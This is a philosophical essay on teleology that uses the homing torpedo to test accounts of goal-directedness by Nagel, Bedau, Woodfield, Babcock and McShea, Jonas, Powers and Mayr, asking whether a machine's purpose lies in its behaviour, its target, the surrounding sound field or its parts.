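Nagel deals with this case directly in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and again in "Teleology Revisited" (1977). According to Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Nagel held that a system is goal-directed "in virtue of the organization of its parts". The system is in its goal state for only some combinations of values of its variables. A change in one variable would take the system out of that state if the others stayed the same, but the change causes the others to compensate.

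Nagel's biological example is human blood, which stays about 90 per cent water. After a person drinks, the kidneys remove water faster and the muscles release it more slowly. For the torpedo, the goal state is a heading that matches the direction of the ship's noise. If the ship moves 20 degrees to the left and nothing else changes, the heading no longer matches. The compensating variables, first the rudder and then the heading, change to restore the match.

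To exclude the marble, Nagel required the variables to be independent. Within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Bedau traces this requirement to Sommerhoff, and Okasha calls it somewhat obscure.

When the string of a pendulum with a 10-newton bob is 30 degrees from the vertical, gravity pulls the bob back along its arc with a force of 5 newtons. At 10 degrees, the force is about 1.7 newtons. The angle determines the force, so a bob of that weight could not hang at 30 degrees with a returning force of 2 newtons. The force on a marble depends in the same way on the slope where it sits.

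By contrast, when a ship is 30 degrees to the left of a torpedo, the torpedo's rudder can be turned left, turned right or in the middle, and all three occur if a fitter disconnects the rudder motor. Nagel made the same point with the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that a steam engine spins. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and reduce the supply of steam. If someone detaches the arms from the engine, they can have any spread at any engine speed. So the balance between speed and steam comes from how someone connected the parts, and no law of nature guarantees it by itself.

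Critics, including Douglas Ehring in 1984, have objected that the independence condition is arbitrary or does not exclude what it should. It might seem arbitrary because the laws of nature govern the torpedo's circuit as strictly as the marble. When the wires are connected, a ship 30 degrees to the left rules out some rudder angles. The variables are independent only if we leave the connection out of the description, and if we can do that for the torpedo, we could also leave out the bowl when we describe the marble.

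Bedau develops the objection more thoroughly by testing several versions of the requirement. The table gives the main fault he finds in each, and the last column shows how that version applies to a torpedo that steers left and right with a single rudder.

| Requirement | Main fault | Homing torpedo |
|---|---|---|
| At least two independent variables | Admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature | Passes |
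| At least two independent restoring forces | Admits a steel pendulum that swings above a magnet | Fails, because it has one rudder |
| Restoring forces that are independent but coordinated | Excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood | Fails, because it has one rudder |
| Deflecting forces independent of restoring forces | Excludes most goal-directed systems, in which correction balances disturbance | Fails whenever it works properly |
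| The same, except for any balance that the system itself brings about | Admits the marble, because the balance depends on the bowl | Passes |
| No simple and direct connection between deflecting and restoring forces | Admits pendulums with enough extra machinery | Passes |

Nagel's later view makes an exception for any balance the system itself brings about. Bedau replies that if the bowl is shattered, the marble no longer returns to its old place, just as a steam engine no longer holds its speed without its governor. Both balances depend on a structure that can be taken apart. Nagel could answer that the governor's arms still exist after they are detached, while a shattered bowl leaves no restoring force to vary. But turning the bowl upside down would leave a force on the marble and reverse its direction, much as crossing the wires reverses the rudder, so the marble and the governor are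 still too similar for Nagel's purposes.

Bedau argues against requiring an indirect connection by imagining an absurd machine. A rubber band holds a steel bob above an electromagnet in a chamber without gravity. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the length of the rubber band depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causes of the bob's movement are remote and complicated, but this doesn't make the bob any more goal-directed.

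### Bedau's alternative

Bedau concludes that the difference is one of value, and that philosophers had been looking for the wrong kind of difference. In his view, a marble in a bowl is not goal-directed because its return to the bottom has no value for anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and an engine's governor benefits the people who use the engine.

Bedau supports this with two cases in which the marble moves as before but now has a beneficiary. In one, an animal has an organ of balance that works like a marble in a bowl. In the other, people put a marble in a bowl on various surfaces to measure how stable the surfaces are. The marble's rolling now contributes to the animal's goal of keeping its balance or to the people's goal of measuring a surface, which makes the marble part of a goal-directed system. Bedau argues that the complexity of the larger system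 does not explain the change, because a solar system is also complex and can contain a simple equilibrium system without either of them having a goal.

He uses "good for" in a stricter sense than "helps to keep going". A flow of water sustains the whirlpool above a bath drain, but the water isn't good for the whirlpool, because a whirlpool has no interests. Water is good for a plant, which can be better or worse off whatever anyone else thinks. Whether such interests come from needs is a separate question.

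A torpedo seems to be in the same position as the whirlpool, because it doesn't benefit from hitting the ship and is destroyed by the hit. If its run benefits anyone, it benefits the navy that fired it. On Bedau's account, the torpedo can therefore count as goal-directed, or at least as part of a goal-directed system, but only because of people outside it. This does not make it "intrinsically purposeful".

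The navy's benefit need not be real, either. In a note, Bedau allows that it may be enough for an appropriate person to have believed or intended that the system would be of value. Without this allowance, a torpedo that sank a friendly ship by mistake would have had no goal. But the allowance makes the goal depend on the machine's history. If an accident in a scrapyard produced an exact copy of the torpedo, the copy would steer towards ships in the same way, but nobody would have intended it to do anything. Unless someone happened to benefit, Bedau would have to say that it was not goal-directed.

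That consequence suggests that an appeal to value answers a different question from the one the marble example raised. Value helps to explain what a thing is for, but many things are for something without steering towards anything. Okasha notes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. An unguided shell is as valuable to a navy as a torpedo, yet it does not home. Bedau can accept this, because he offers value as a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. But even if value is required, some difference in how the torpedo works must also separate it from the shell.

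### The difference that remains

Jonas's contrast between a pull and a signal explains that difference better than Nagel's independence condition does. A push that moves a 5-gram marble 2 centimetres up the side of a bowl gives it about a thousandth of a joule, and the marble uses that energy to roll back. When a wave knocks a torpedo off course, the energy for turning back comes from the battery, not the wave, and the change in the sound only controls how the torpedo uses that energy.

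The same test excludes Bedau's pendulums. Pulling a steel bob away from a magnet takes work, and that work supplies the energy for its return. The machine with the waterfall and the bridge has many extra causes, but none of them responds to where the bob is. If an engineer added a sensor that detected the bob's position and switched the magnet to bring it back, the machine would home on the bob's resting place as a thermostat controls a room's temperature. This would change what the machine does, even if nobody benefited.

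Bedau would not accept this solution. He says that conclusions similar to those he draws about behaviour also apply to accounts based on internal structure, such as feedback loops. He may be right if "goal-directed" has to imply a beneficiary. But in the neutral sense, which leaves open whether the system has a purpose, his examples do not show that a system with a feedback loop differs from a marble only in being more complicated.

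The line between a pull and a signal is not perfectly sharp. Some old windmills had a fantail, a small wheel at the back that turned the mill's cap until the main sails faced the wind. The wind provided both the error signal and the power to correct it. Most engineers would still call this feedback, though the power test alone would exclude it. But the fantail's builder could have reversed its gearing so that it turned the sails away from the wind.

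Okasha doubts that any account of this kind, based on a system's behaviour, can make goal-directedness objective. He has other reasons besides the marble. Such accounts do not identify a single goal for each process, and they cannot easily handle goals that do not exist, as when a salmon swims towards a stream that has dried up. The processes called goal-directed are also very different from one another. A biologist cannot learn how a salmon finds its stream from knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog, and people may group the two together only because both remind them of someone pursuing an aim.

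He thinks the best hope for an objective account is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. A system could do this by comparing that inner state with its actual state and then reducing the difference. By this standard, a straight-running torpedo has a better claim to an inner representation of its goal than a simple homing torpedo, even though it ignores the ship. Its gyroscope represents the course the crew chose, whereas nothing in the homing torpedo obviously represents a ship or a hit.

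Homing therefore differs objectively from falling, though the difference is more modest than the word "purpose" suggests. The torpedo detects when it has strayed from a certain heading and uses energy from a separate source to reduce the error, whether or not anyone is watching. The same kind of control refills a cistern and keeps a room warm. A cistern doesn't have a purpose of its own merely because it refills, so steering can't by itself give the torpedo one.

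## Whether the purpose lies outside the torpedo, in the target or the sound field

The torpedo might have a purpose because of what it steers towards, most obviously the ship, although steering alone does not give it one. On this view, a goal is an external object, and behaviour has that goal if it tends to bring the behaving thing and the object together. Rosenblueth and colleagues came close to this view when they defined a goal by a correlation with another object or event. The view is attractive because anyone can see the ship, so nobody has to look inside the torpedo or assume that it thinks.

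### Missing objects and too many goals

Taylor objected that people search for things that do not exist. A knight who rides from castle to castle looking for the Holy Grail is behaving purposefully, but if there is no Grail, there is no object for him to reach. The last castle he visits cannot be his goal either, because he is not looking for a castle.

The American philosopher Israel Scheffler discussed this problem in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) as the difficulty of the missing goal-object. It arises with real objects as well as legendary ones, since a cat may crouch at a mouse-hole after the mouse has left by another way. If the mouse made the crouching purposeful, the crouching would become purposeless when the mouse left, although nothing about the cat had changed.

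Scheffler also raised the difficulty of multiple goals. A cat may get a mouse by waiting at a mouse hole, but if its owners are kind, waiting there may also get it a bowl of cream. If the goal is whatever the behaviour would lead to in a range of circumstances, the cat is waiting for the cream as much as for the mouse.

With a torpedo, the surplus goals are even harder to remove. A torpedo that reaches a ship also reaches the barnacles on its hull. Moving the ship and firing again will not show which was the goal, because the barnacles move with the ship. Scraping the hull would rule out the barnacles, but not other candidates such as the hull plates and the propellers.

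Naming the ship as the torpedo's goal is incomplete, because a goal is a state, such as contact with the ship or its destruction, rather than an object. A torpedo can achieve either of these without the other. One with a faulty detonator may hit the hull and do no damage, while one with a magnetic fuse may explode under the keel without touching it. A practice torpedo with no explosive can steer in the same way as both, so although the navy wants destruction, nothing in the steering makes destruction the goal rather than contact.

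### An empty sea, a decoy and a return

If a crew fires a homing torpedo where there is no ship, there is no noise on either side for the steering to correct towards, and the torpedo runs until its battery is flat. The crew has wasted a torpedo, but the steering has not malfunctioned. If a goal has to be an actual object, this torpedo has no goal until a ship comes within range. It then acquires one, although no part of the torpedo has changed.

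Some torpedoes circle until they pick up a sound, and in an empty sea the circling looks rather like the knight's search. It is connected with ships by what the torpedo would do if a ship's noise reached it. A defender of external goals could therefore say that the goal is whatever kind of thing the torpedo would home on, rather than an actual object. This solves the problem of the missing object, but it also changes the goal, because the torpedo would home on any source of suitable noise, which need not be a ship.

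In the Second World War, Allied ships protected themselves from the German T5 torpedo by towing a noise-maker called the Foxer, a set of metal pipes or bars that knocked together in the water. A T5 that homed on the Foxer steered correctly and reached the source of the noise, but missed the ship. If a torpedo's goal is the object it reaches, then this torpedo's goal was the Foxer and it succeeded, although people would naturally say it was deceived. Under that definition, no decoy could deceive a torpedo, because any decoy it reached would be its goal.

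The T5 could also turn back on the U-boat that had fired it, so U-boat crews dived and kept quiet after firing. Unlike a torpedo that followed a Foxer, one that turned back would reach a real vessel and might sink it. The table shows how each of the three runs measures up against three possible goals.

| Run | Pointing at the noise | Reaching a vessel | Reaching an enemy vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
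| Empty sea | Nothing to point at | Fails | Fails |
| Towed noise-maker | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Return to the U-boat | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The crew cared about the last column, whether the vessel is an enemy. No receptor on board registers this, and nobody could discover it by examining the vessel's steel, because it depends on who is at war with whom. If the two governments signed an armistice during the run, the ship would stop being an enemy, while the ship itself, its noise and the torpedo's course stayed the same. The target can therefore at most be what the torpedo is pointing at, and can't by itself make the torpedo's goal an enemy ship.

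### Woodfield's answer

The philosopher Andrew Woodfield concluded in *Teleology* (1976) that a goal must be represented inside the system that has it. He called this view internalist and contrasted it with externalist views, which define goals by behaviour and its surroundings. His central case, like Taylor's, is a person who acts on a desire and a belief. He thought simpler systems have goals only to the extent that their inner states resemble wants and beliefs.

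This solves the problem of the Grail, because the knight's idea of the Grail can guide his search whether or not the Grail exists. It also reduces the number of goals, since the cat may expect a mouse without expecting cream. And it explains deception, because a man who shoots at a wooden duck has a duck in mind.

This answer doesn't help much with a simple homing torpedo, because nothing in the torpedo obviously represents a ship. On Woodfield's account, the Foxer did not deceive the torpedo, since the torpedo contained no idea of a ship for the Foxer to match. A more elaborate weapon might store an image of its target, but the decoy problem would arise again, because someone would have to explain why the image represented ships and not everything that looks like a ship to the sensor. Woodfield is right about the knight, but his answer would apply to a machine only if the machine had a representation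 that was specifically of its target.

### The torpedo inside a field of sound

The ship's noise is also outside the torpedo, and on one recent theory this noise directs the torpedo. In *Recent Research*, McShea dates his "field theory" to a 2012 paper and uses the homing torpedo as an example of a small entity guided by a larger field around it, in this case a field of sound. He has since developed the theory with Gunnar Babcock.

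*An externalist teleology* (Babcock and McShea, 2021) begins from Aristotle's distinction between natural things, such as oaks, which have an internal source of change, and artefacts, such as beds, which get their direction from a craftsman. Babcock and McShea reject internal sources of direction altogether. They keep the idea that direction comes from outside, but the source need not be a person. Sunlight, for example, can guide a young sunflower without anyone intending it to.

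In this theory, a field is a physical structure that surrounds smaller things and can act on at least some of them, with an influence that extends over a region and not just one point. The definition is deliberately broad and covers magnetic fields, chemical gradients and the wall of a balloon, which keeps the gas molecules inside. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, even apply it to the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic, which can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from a single caribou. Caribou tend to move to where there are fewer mosquitoes, so the mosquitoes together form a "mosquito field" that directs the herd.

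The argument about the torpedo runs as follows.

1. To keep finding its way to a ship, a torpedo needs information about where the ship is.
2. The torpedo's parts, taken by themselves, contain no such information.
3. The sound coming from the ship does contain it.
4. So the sound field guides the torpedo, and the parts carry out the guidance.

Babcock and McShea explain persistence and plasticity without supposing that a future collision acts on the present. The ship's noise is already present everywhere within range, so the torpedo can turn towards the ship from any point there, whether a current pushed it to that point or a crew released it there.

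McShea and Babcock still give the mechanism a necessary role. In *Elusive but everywhere*, they write, "Mechanisms respond and execute; fields guide and direct." Their explanations have three levels, with the field above, the guided thing in the middle and its mechanisms below. For the torpedo, these are the sound, the torpedo as a whole, and the hydrophones, circuit and rudder.

*Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) explains that "external" means external to the thing the field guides. The chemical gradients that guide cells in an embryo are outside the cells but inside the embryo, so whether the guidance is internal or external depends on whether we mean the cell or the embryo. For the torpedo as a whole, the ship's noise is clearly external.

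### Blocking the field and crossing the wires

An experimenter can test whether a field is needed by blocking it. Dung beetles roll their balls of dung away from the pile in a straight line so that other beetles do not steal them. When researchers fitted beetles with small head shields that hid the night sky, the beetles lost their way, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to straight paths. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, take such results as evidence that beetles steer by light from the sky and not by an internal map. The equivalent test for a torpedo would be to stop the target ship's engines. With no noise to follow, the torpedo would stop homing.

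The experiment shows that the beetle needs the sky to orient itself. It does not show that the sky, rather than the beetle, directs the journey, because damaging the beetle's eyes would presumably disorient it too. Similarly, a torpedo stops homing if the noise stops or if someone cuts the wires from its hydrophones. Homing requires both the noise and the wires, so showing that each is necessary cannot show which matters more.

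A better test changes the sound field and the steering mechanism separately. Suppose an engineer puts a loudspeaker to the left or right of a torpedo in a tank, and either connects the steering wires correctly or crosses them.

| Wiring | Noise on the left | Noise on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Turns left | Turns right |
| Crossed | Turns right | Turns left |

Which way the torpedo turns depends on both where the noise is and how the torpedo is wired, so no one can predict the turn from only one of these. The table gives no reason to attribute the direction of the turn to the noise alone.

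Babcock and McShea discuss a similar case in biology. They imagine an organism that moves towards light in one phase of its life and away from it in another, because a gene has switched. They reply that this involves two goal-directed systems. Light directs the organism's movement in both phases, and something else, larger than the gene, probably directs the switch. Similarly, one could say that sound directs both torpedoes and that a fitter set the wiring of each. But this reply concedes that the light does not determine whether the organism approaches or avoids it. The sound field likewise gives a torpedo a direction to steer by, but something else determines whether that direction is a goal.

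Unlike the wiring, the sound at the hydrophones changes during a run, so changes in the sound explain why the torpedo turns left at one moment and right at the next. If "guidance" means only this changing information, the sound field does guide the torpedo. This conclusion is true but weaker than the claim that internal sources of direction do not exist.

The torpedo also has to put the information into a usable form. Suppose a ship is 500 metres directly to the left of a torpedo half a metre wide. If loudness simply fell with the square of the distance, the sound would be about 0.2 per cent more intense on the near side than on the far side. The useful difference comes from the torpedo's body, which shields the far side from the sound. The sound waves travel from the direction of the ship, so the information was in the water before the torpedo arrived, but much of the difference in loudness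 that moves the rudder would not exist without the torpedo.

McShea and Babcock contrast their theory with that of the cyberneticists, who they say explained homing by feedback mechanisms inside the torpedo. This contrast overstates the disagreement. Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately set internal structure aside and defined feedback by the signals that come from the goal. The loop that steers a torpedo passes through both the water and the circuit. Field theory usefully draws attention to the part in the water, but the rest of the loop is equally part of the steering.

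### The decoy and the drifting log

Field theory explains how the Foxer decoyed torpedoes. The noise-maker changed the sound field, and the torpedo followed the field it was in. The same explanation covers the torpedo that turned back on its U-boat. In an empty sea there is no field from a ship, so the theory does not predict homing. The theory explains these cases without supposing that a missing ship guides the torpedo or that the torpedo contains a picture of a ship.

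The difficulty is in identifying the torpedo's goal. Babcock and McShea say that guidance must come from a source with access to information about the goal. If the goal was the ship, the Foxer's noise guided the torpedo well without providing that information. If the goal was the Foxer, the noise did provide it, but then the torpedo made no mistake. The theory explains the torpedo's path well without settling which object was its goal.

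The ship's noise also reaches a log drifting near the torpedo, and the log even shields one of its own sides from the sound. But the log does not turn towards the ship. Since the sound is the same for both, the torpedo must home because it has hydrophones, a circuit, a rudder and a source of power, which the log lacks.

Babcock and McShea regard fields as necessary for goal-directedness but not sufficient, and point out that most things in the Milky Way do not steer by it. They accept that one has to understand an object's internal mechanisms to know whether it will behave in a goal-directed way when it enters a field. The log is therefore not a counterexample to their theory. But the example makes it hard to say that the purpose is in the field, because the same field can surround a torpedo and a log and only the torpedo responds.

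On this theory, the log may even have a goal of its own, though that goal would not be the ship. Babcock and McShea count a marble in a bowl as minimally goal-directed because gravity guides it to the bottom, and they say the same of a rock that falls down a well. A log that a river keeps carrying back to midstream would seem to qualify too, with the current as its field. They therefore reject Nagel and Bedau's assumption that an account of goal-directedness fails if it counts the marble as goal-directed.

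García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that field theory describes too many physical processes as teleological. He distinguishes "terminal" processes, which end in greater entropy, or disorder, from "targeted" ones, which use the same physical tendencies to stay away from equilibrium. Heat spreading through a cold room is terminal. A living cell, which is targeted, uses flows of energy and matter to keep itself organised and helps produce the conditions that guide it. He thinks field theory, which models everything on artefacts, cannot account for this.

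His distinction would exclude the marble and the log, and probably the torpedo too, because the torpedo uses its battery to hold a heading but does nothing to keep itself in existence. Someone who only wanted to separate homing from drifting would find this too strict. The objection is therefore strongest against field theory as an account of living things.

McShea and Babcock defend the breadth of their theory by saying that goal-directedness comes in degrees. A thing has more of it if it contains more levels of nested structure, or more such systems side by side. They compare a marble, which has no relevant levels inside it, with a beetle, which has many. The levels do have to be relevant, because a beetle that curled up and rolled to the bottom of a bowl would still contain all its levels, but its rolling would be no more goal-directed than the marble's. The relevant levels are the ones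 that respond to the field and change the movement. In a torpedo, those are the levels at which a signal controls a separate supply of energy, and the marble and the log have none.

### A missile with no signal from its target

Some missiles fly to a position that a crew stored in them before launch. The target need not send out sound, heat or anything else, and may be an empty patch of desert. These missiles test the claim that information about the goal has to come from a field outside the missile.

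If such a missile uses satellite navigation, field theorists can point to the satellite signals. *Field goals*, the abstract of a conference talk on the theory, similarly describes an autonomous car as following GPS signals to a waypoint. But a car can get only its position from these signals, not its passenger's destination. Two cars side by side receive nearly the same signals and may drive to different towns because their passengers have entered different addresses.

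The same difficulty arises for sea turtles, one of the theory's standard examples. The turtles use the earth's magnetic field to return to the beach where they hatched, and Babcock and McShea call the field their only source of information about the path. Yet two turtles that hatched on different beaches may meet in mid-ocean, where the field is the same for both. If each is to swim to its own beach, something in the turtles has to differ. So although the field can indicate a turtle's position, it can't by itself determine which beach is the goal.

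Other missiles navigate without satellites. They carry gyroscopes, as a straight-running torpedo does, and accelerometers, which measure changes in speed. A computer uses these measurements to work out how far the missile has moved from its launching point and compares the result with the stored destination. If a gust pushes the missile sideways, the instruments register the push and the missile steers back. If the crew launches it from somewhere else and enters the new position, it can still reach the same destination. So the missile has persistence and plasticity, within limits, without a field that carries information about the target.

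Babcock and McShea argue against relying on stored information. They ask us to imagine self-driving cars with no map or satellite signals, in which someone has programmed every turn of the steering wheel for every possible trip. They say such a system is possible but would be badly engineered. Similarly, a beetle that relied on a fixed series of footfalls would be lost as soon as something knocked it off course.

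This is a good argument against a stored list of movements, but the missile stores a destination and tracks its own position, so it can correct for a gust. The missile's weakness is that errors in its instruments build up. If its heading measurement is off by one degree, it will be about 1.7 kilometres to the side after flying 100 kilometres, and nothing on board will detect the error. In this respect it resembles the old mechanical watch that McShea and Babcock contrast with a modern one that corrects itself using signals from a phone. An outside signal would make the missile more accurate, but the missile corrects its course without one.

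How much this damages field theory depends on the version of the theory. In the 2021 paper, Babcock and McShea say they are reporting what appears to be a regularity among goal-directed things, not offering necessary and sufficient conditions, so an exception does little harm to their claim. In *Elusive but everywhere* they propose that fields direct the action of all goal-directed entities, and the missile is a counterexample to that unless some surrounding field can be found that directs it. Air and gravity surround the missile and affect its flight, but neither contains information about where the target is, which the argument for the sound field depended on.

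### What guides the torpedo and whose purpose it is

Even where the theory works best, it identifies what guides the torpedo but not whose purpose the run serves. Someone can supply the guidance without having the purpose. A destroyer's propellers make the sound that guides a torpedo towards it, but the crew do not aim to sink their own ship, and they would stop the noise if they could do so and still escape.

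Babcock and McShea say that a field needs no intentions or desires to direct something, and they distinguish being goal-directed from being self-directed. In *Agency as Internal Control* they compare two swimmers who move away from a beach. A rip current carries one out against her will, while the other swims out to get away from noisy children. On their theory both are goal-directed, but only the second swimmer directs herself, because her movement comes from her own wish for quiet. They think such wishes are probably large patterns of activity in the brain, which act as fields on the smaller systems that control movement.

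On this account, a thing directs itself only if it contains both a field and something that the field guides. Babcock and McShea regard a bacterium as an agent to a small degree because it contains both and controls the flagellum that propels it. By the same reasoning, a torpedo might be a very slight agent, since its circuit controls its rudder. But then what made it an agent would be inside the casing, not in the ship's noise.

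They do include an owner when they discuss tools. They say a hammer has the function of driving nails only as part of a larger system that includes a person, whose intentions form a field that contains the hammer. This fits poorly with their definition of a field as a physical structure that surrounds what it guides. If the carpenter's intentions are patterns in her brain, the hammer is outside them. The definition fits even less well for a torpedo several kilometres from the crew that fired it. The crew's intentions may well explain what the torpedo is for, but they don't surround it as the sound does.

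Nahas holds that a goal must belong to an agent. If he is right, even a complete description of the sound field could not show that there is a goal, because the field might explain every turn of the rudder without containing anyone who wanted the ship sunk. A field theorist could reply that this requirement just builds a mind or an organism into the word "goal". That reply is fair if "goal-directed" is meant in the neutral sense, since the torpedo's movements can be explained without an agent. It is less effective if the question is about intrinsic purpose, meaning whether the purpose is the torpedo's own.

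Nahas and Sachs (2023), in *What's at stake in the debate over naturalizing teleology?*, trace some of the confusion to two different aims. A biologist may want a better description of how organisms behave, while a philosopher may want to know how purposes fit into nature. They note that field theory treats a heat-seeking missile as goal-directed in the same way as a bacterium that follows a sugar gradient. They think McShea and Babcock make the step from explaining behaviour to answering the philosophical question look too simple. Grouping the missile with the bacterium can still help to describe their behaviour, because it suggests looking for the gradient that each one follows. The Allied crews who towed the Foxer had to know which sounds the T5 would follow, but they didn't need to know whether the purpose was the torpedo's own.

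## Whether any single part holds the purpose

If the purpose is the torpedo's own, the obvious place to look for it is in the torpedo's parts. Jonas searched them in "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953), which he revised for his book *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966).

### Jonas's survey

Jonas considered the engine, the receptor, the transmission of the receptor's signal, the amplifier and the steering gear. His argument runs roughly as follows.

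1. If one part holds the purpose of hitting the ship, that part's own activity must be directed to the hit.
2. The parts are the engine, receptor, transmission, amplifier and steering gear.
3. Each of them works only by running down a difference in energy, as a battery does when it discharges.
4. Such a process tends towards the state in which the difference has gone, whether or not the torpedo hits anything.
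5. So no part's activity is directed to the hit.
6. So no part holds the purpose.

The third premise refers to a general tendency that physicists describe as an increase in entropy. According to *Naturalized Teleology* (Sachs, 2022), Jonas argued that a regulator that replaces a human pilot can resist this tendency no better than the rest of the torpedo can. If a part had any purpose of its own, it would be to run down, as the clock does.

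The conclusion about these five parts is right, but the third premise is a poor reason for it. Everything that happens in a body or a machine uses up some difference in energy, including what people do on purpose. A surgeon's hand muscles use chemical energy, and nobody infers from this that the surgeon isn't trying to do anything.

A better reason is that each part would do the same job in a device that had nothing to do with ships.

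| Part | What it does in the torpedo | Where it could do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | Turns the propeller while the battery lasts | A pleasure boat |
| Receptor | Turns sound in the water into a voltage | A recorder of whale song |
| Transmission | Carries the voltage along a wire | A telephone |
| Amplifier | Produces a stronger copy of the voltage | A record player |
| Steering gear | Moves the rudder when current reaches it | A ferry |

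The amplifier in a homing torpedo strengthens the signal from a hydrophone. If someone moved it to a record player, the same amplifier, unchanged, would strengthen the signal from the needle. Its connection with ships comes from its place in the torpedo, so someone who examined the amplifier alone would find no sign that it had been used to hit a ship.

Jonas's list fits a wartime torpedo well enough, but it omits the parts that seem to specify what the machine is to do. Someone who believed in an inner purpose would probably choose those parts first.

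### The reference value

A control engineer would look for the *reference value*, the value at which a control system holds whatever it senses. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter on control theory, gives the example of a car's cruise control. When the driver presses the "set" button at 65 miles per hour, an electrical signal starts to represent that speed. The system compares this signal with the measured speed and adjusts the fuel to reduce the difference.

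The reference value differs from the other parts because it determines what the system works towards. On a steeper hill, the cruise control supplies more fuel but still works towards 65. If the driver resets the reference to 55, the same sensor and throttle work towards 55. *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers et al., 2011) identifies only two independent variables in a control loop, the reference signal and the disturbance. The disturbance comes from outside, so of the two, only the reference could be the system's own.

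William Powers, a physicist and engineer who applied control theory to psychology, wrote in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose". He had in mind experiments in which a person uses a lever to keep a moving pointer beside a mark on a screen. Experimenters call the distance between pointer and mark the "error", but the person could just as well hold the pointer an inch to the left. The experimenter could then only stop and persuade the person to aim at the mark. Powers thought psychologists had overlooked people's purposes because their subjects usually cooperated.

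It is not clear that a torpedo with two hydrophones has a reference value at all. Its steering follows a rule of the form

rudder angle = *g* × (left signal − right signal − *r*),

where *g* is the strength of the steering and *r* is the reference value. In the simple torpedo *r* is zero, but no component stores the zero. An engineer who looked for it would find only the circuit that subtracts one signal from the other.

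The engineer could add a reference value, *r*, by feeding a small fixed voltage into the subtraction. Suppose the two signals differ by one unit for every degree between the torpedo's heading and the ship, and the engineer sets *r* at 10. The torpedo now settles with the ship 10 degrees to the left of its nose. The source of the voltage is a physical part that someone could point to and remove. But a left hydrophone that had lost some sensitivity would have much the same effect, and nobody would call that loss a new purpose. An outside observer could not easily tell which had happened.

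The altered torpedo would probably still reach a stationary ship. It would approach along a shallow spiral, travelling about 1,015 metres from a starting distance of 1,000 metres. So two torpedoes with different reference values can both hit the same ship.

Powers's theory separates the reference value from the hit even further. He held that a control system controls what it senses, not what it does. The diagram that Wiener had made standard has an arrow labelled "output" leading out of the loop. Powers proposed relabelling it "irrelevant side effects", because effects that never return to the system's input matter only to an outside observer or user. For the torpedo, sinking the ship is such a side effect. If the torpedo has a purpose on Powers's theory, it is to keep two sounds equal, which is not what anyone in the dispute meant by its purpose.

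He also limited the claim to natural control systems, because users set the references of artificial ones from outside. A user can raise or lower the cruise control's set speed by pressing a button, but a passenger has no such control over a driver. If she asks him to slow down, he may speed up to annoy her. The distinction is sensible, but it undermines the idea that the reference signal holds the purpose by itself, because one of two physically identical signals could be a purpose and the other not, depending on what had set them.

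### A stored image

Some modern missiles store an image of the target and compare it with the view from a camera. The image looks like a more promising place for the purpose than a reference value of zero, because it shows the target and an engineer can say which memory chip holds it. The image also comes closer to the inner representation that Woodfield required for a goal.

An image of a ship may explain which object the missile picks out, but a purpose also requires something to be done about that object, and the image does not specify what. The same image could guide a missile that strikes the ship, a drone that brings it medicine, or a ferry that avoids it. The missile approaches the ship because of how the rest of the system uses the result of the comparison, and the chip would hold the same pattern if the rest of the system used that result differently.

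### Mayr's program

A program specifies what to do. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought that programs explained goal-directed behaviour in both organisms and machines. In a 1961 article, reproduced on the email list Darwin-L (1993), he wrote that an individual's purposive action, so far as it rests on the genetic code, is "no more nor less purposive" than the action of a suitably programmed computer.

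Mayr developed the idea in 1974. As Nahas recounts, he called a process *teleonomic* if it "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". A program in his sense is something material that exists before the process starts. He contrasted such processes with *teleomatic* ones, which reach an end passively through natural laws, as a falling stone does. *The Idea of Teleology* (Mayr 1992) gives the example of a rainstorm, which has an endpoint but no goal. A fertilised egg has a goal, the adult, and the program for producing it is there from the beginning. Requiring a program lets Mayr exclude Jonas's clock, as the 1943 definition could not, because the clock's spring unwinds without carrying out instructions.

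Mayr also thought that Rosenblueth and colleagues had emphasised the wrong thing. He argued that negative feedback makes the pursuit of a goal more precise but never determines the goal. He described feedback devices as "only executive mechanisms", which carry out a program. A thermostat uses feedback to hold a room at 20 degrees, for example, but a person chose that temperature. Nahas points out that Mayr's account therefore moved the explanation of goal-directed behaviour from how a whole system works to one part of it.

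In the simplest torpedoes, it is hard to find a single part that holds the purpose. The Mark 24's circuit had no stored instructions. If we count its wiring as its program, the purpose lies in how the parts were connected rather than in any one of them.

A computer-controlled torpedo has a program in its memory, which might include an instruction to turn the rudder left when the left signal is stronger. But the memory only stores the instruction, and the processor would carry out other instructions just as well. Geneticists faced a similar question about DNA. Nahas describes a 1956 meeting at which David Nanney contrasted the view of DNA as a "master molecule" that directs the cell with the view that it stores information the whole cell uses.

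Mayr's remarks about torpedoes raise a further difficulty for the view that the program holds the purpose. He held that a torpedo can behave teleonomically when it runs, but that nothing about a torpedo in storage makes it goal-directed. He compared the stored torpedo to a poison, which can kill someone but does not have killing as its goal. Yet a torpedo with a program in its memory has the same program in storage as in the water. If the program were enough for goal-directedness, the stored torpedo would be goal-directed too. Mayr can avoid this conclusion because his definition requires the *operation* of a program, but operating the program takes a processor, a battery, a rudder and sound to home on.

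He also remarked that a naval officer, not the torpedo, determines the torpedo's target. This is only roughly true of a homing torpedo, since an officer may fire at one ship in a convoy and sink another. But given this remark, Mayr's argument about feedback also counts against his own candidate, the program. If feedback is merely executive because it carries out a goal set by a program, then so is the torpedo's program, which carries out a goal set by an officer or a programmer.

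Nahas discusses two ambiguities that the historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller found in the idea of a genetic program. One is whether genes control or are controlled, since biologists described them as both the switches and the things the switches turn on. Genes would have to activate and regulate themselves to be the source of an organism's purposes, and Nahas says the evidence has not supported this.

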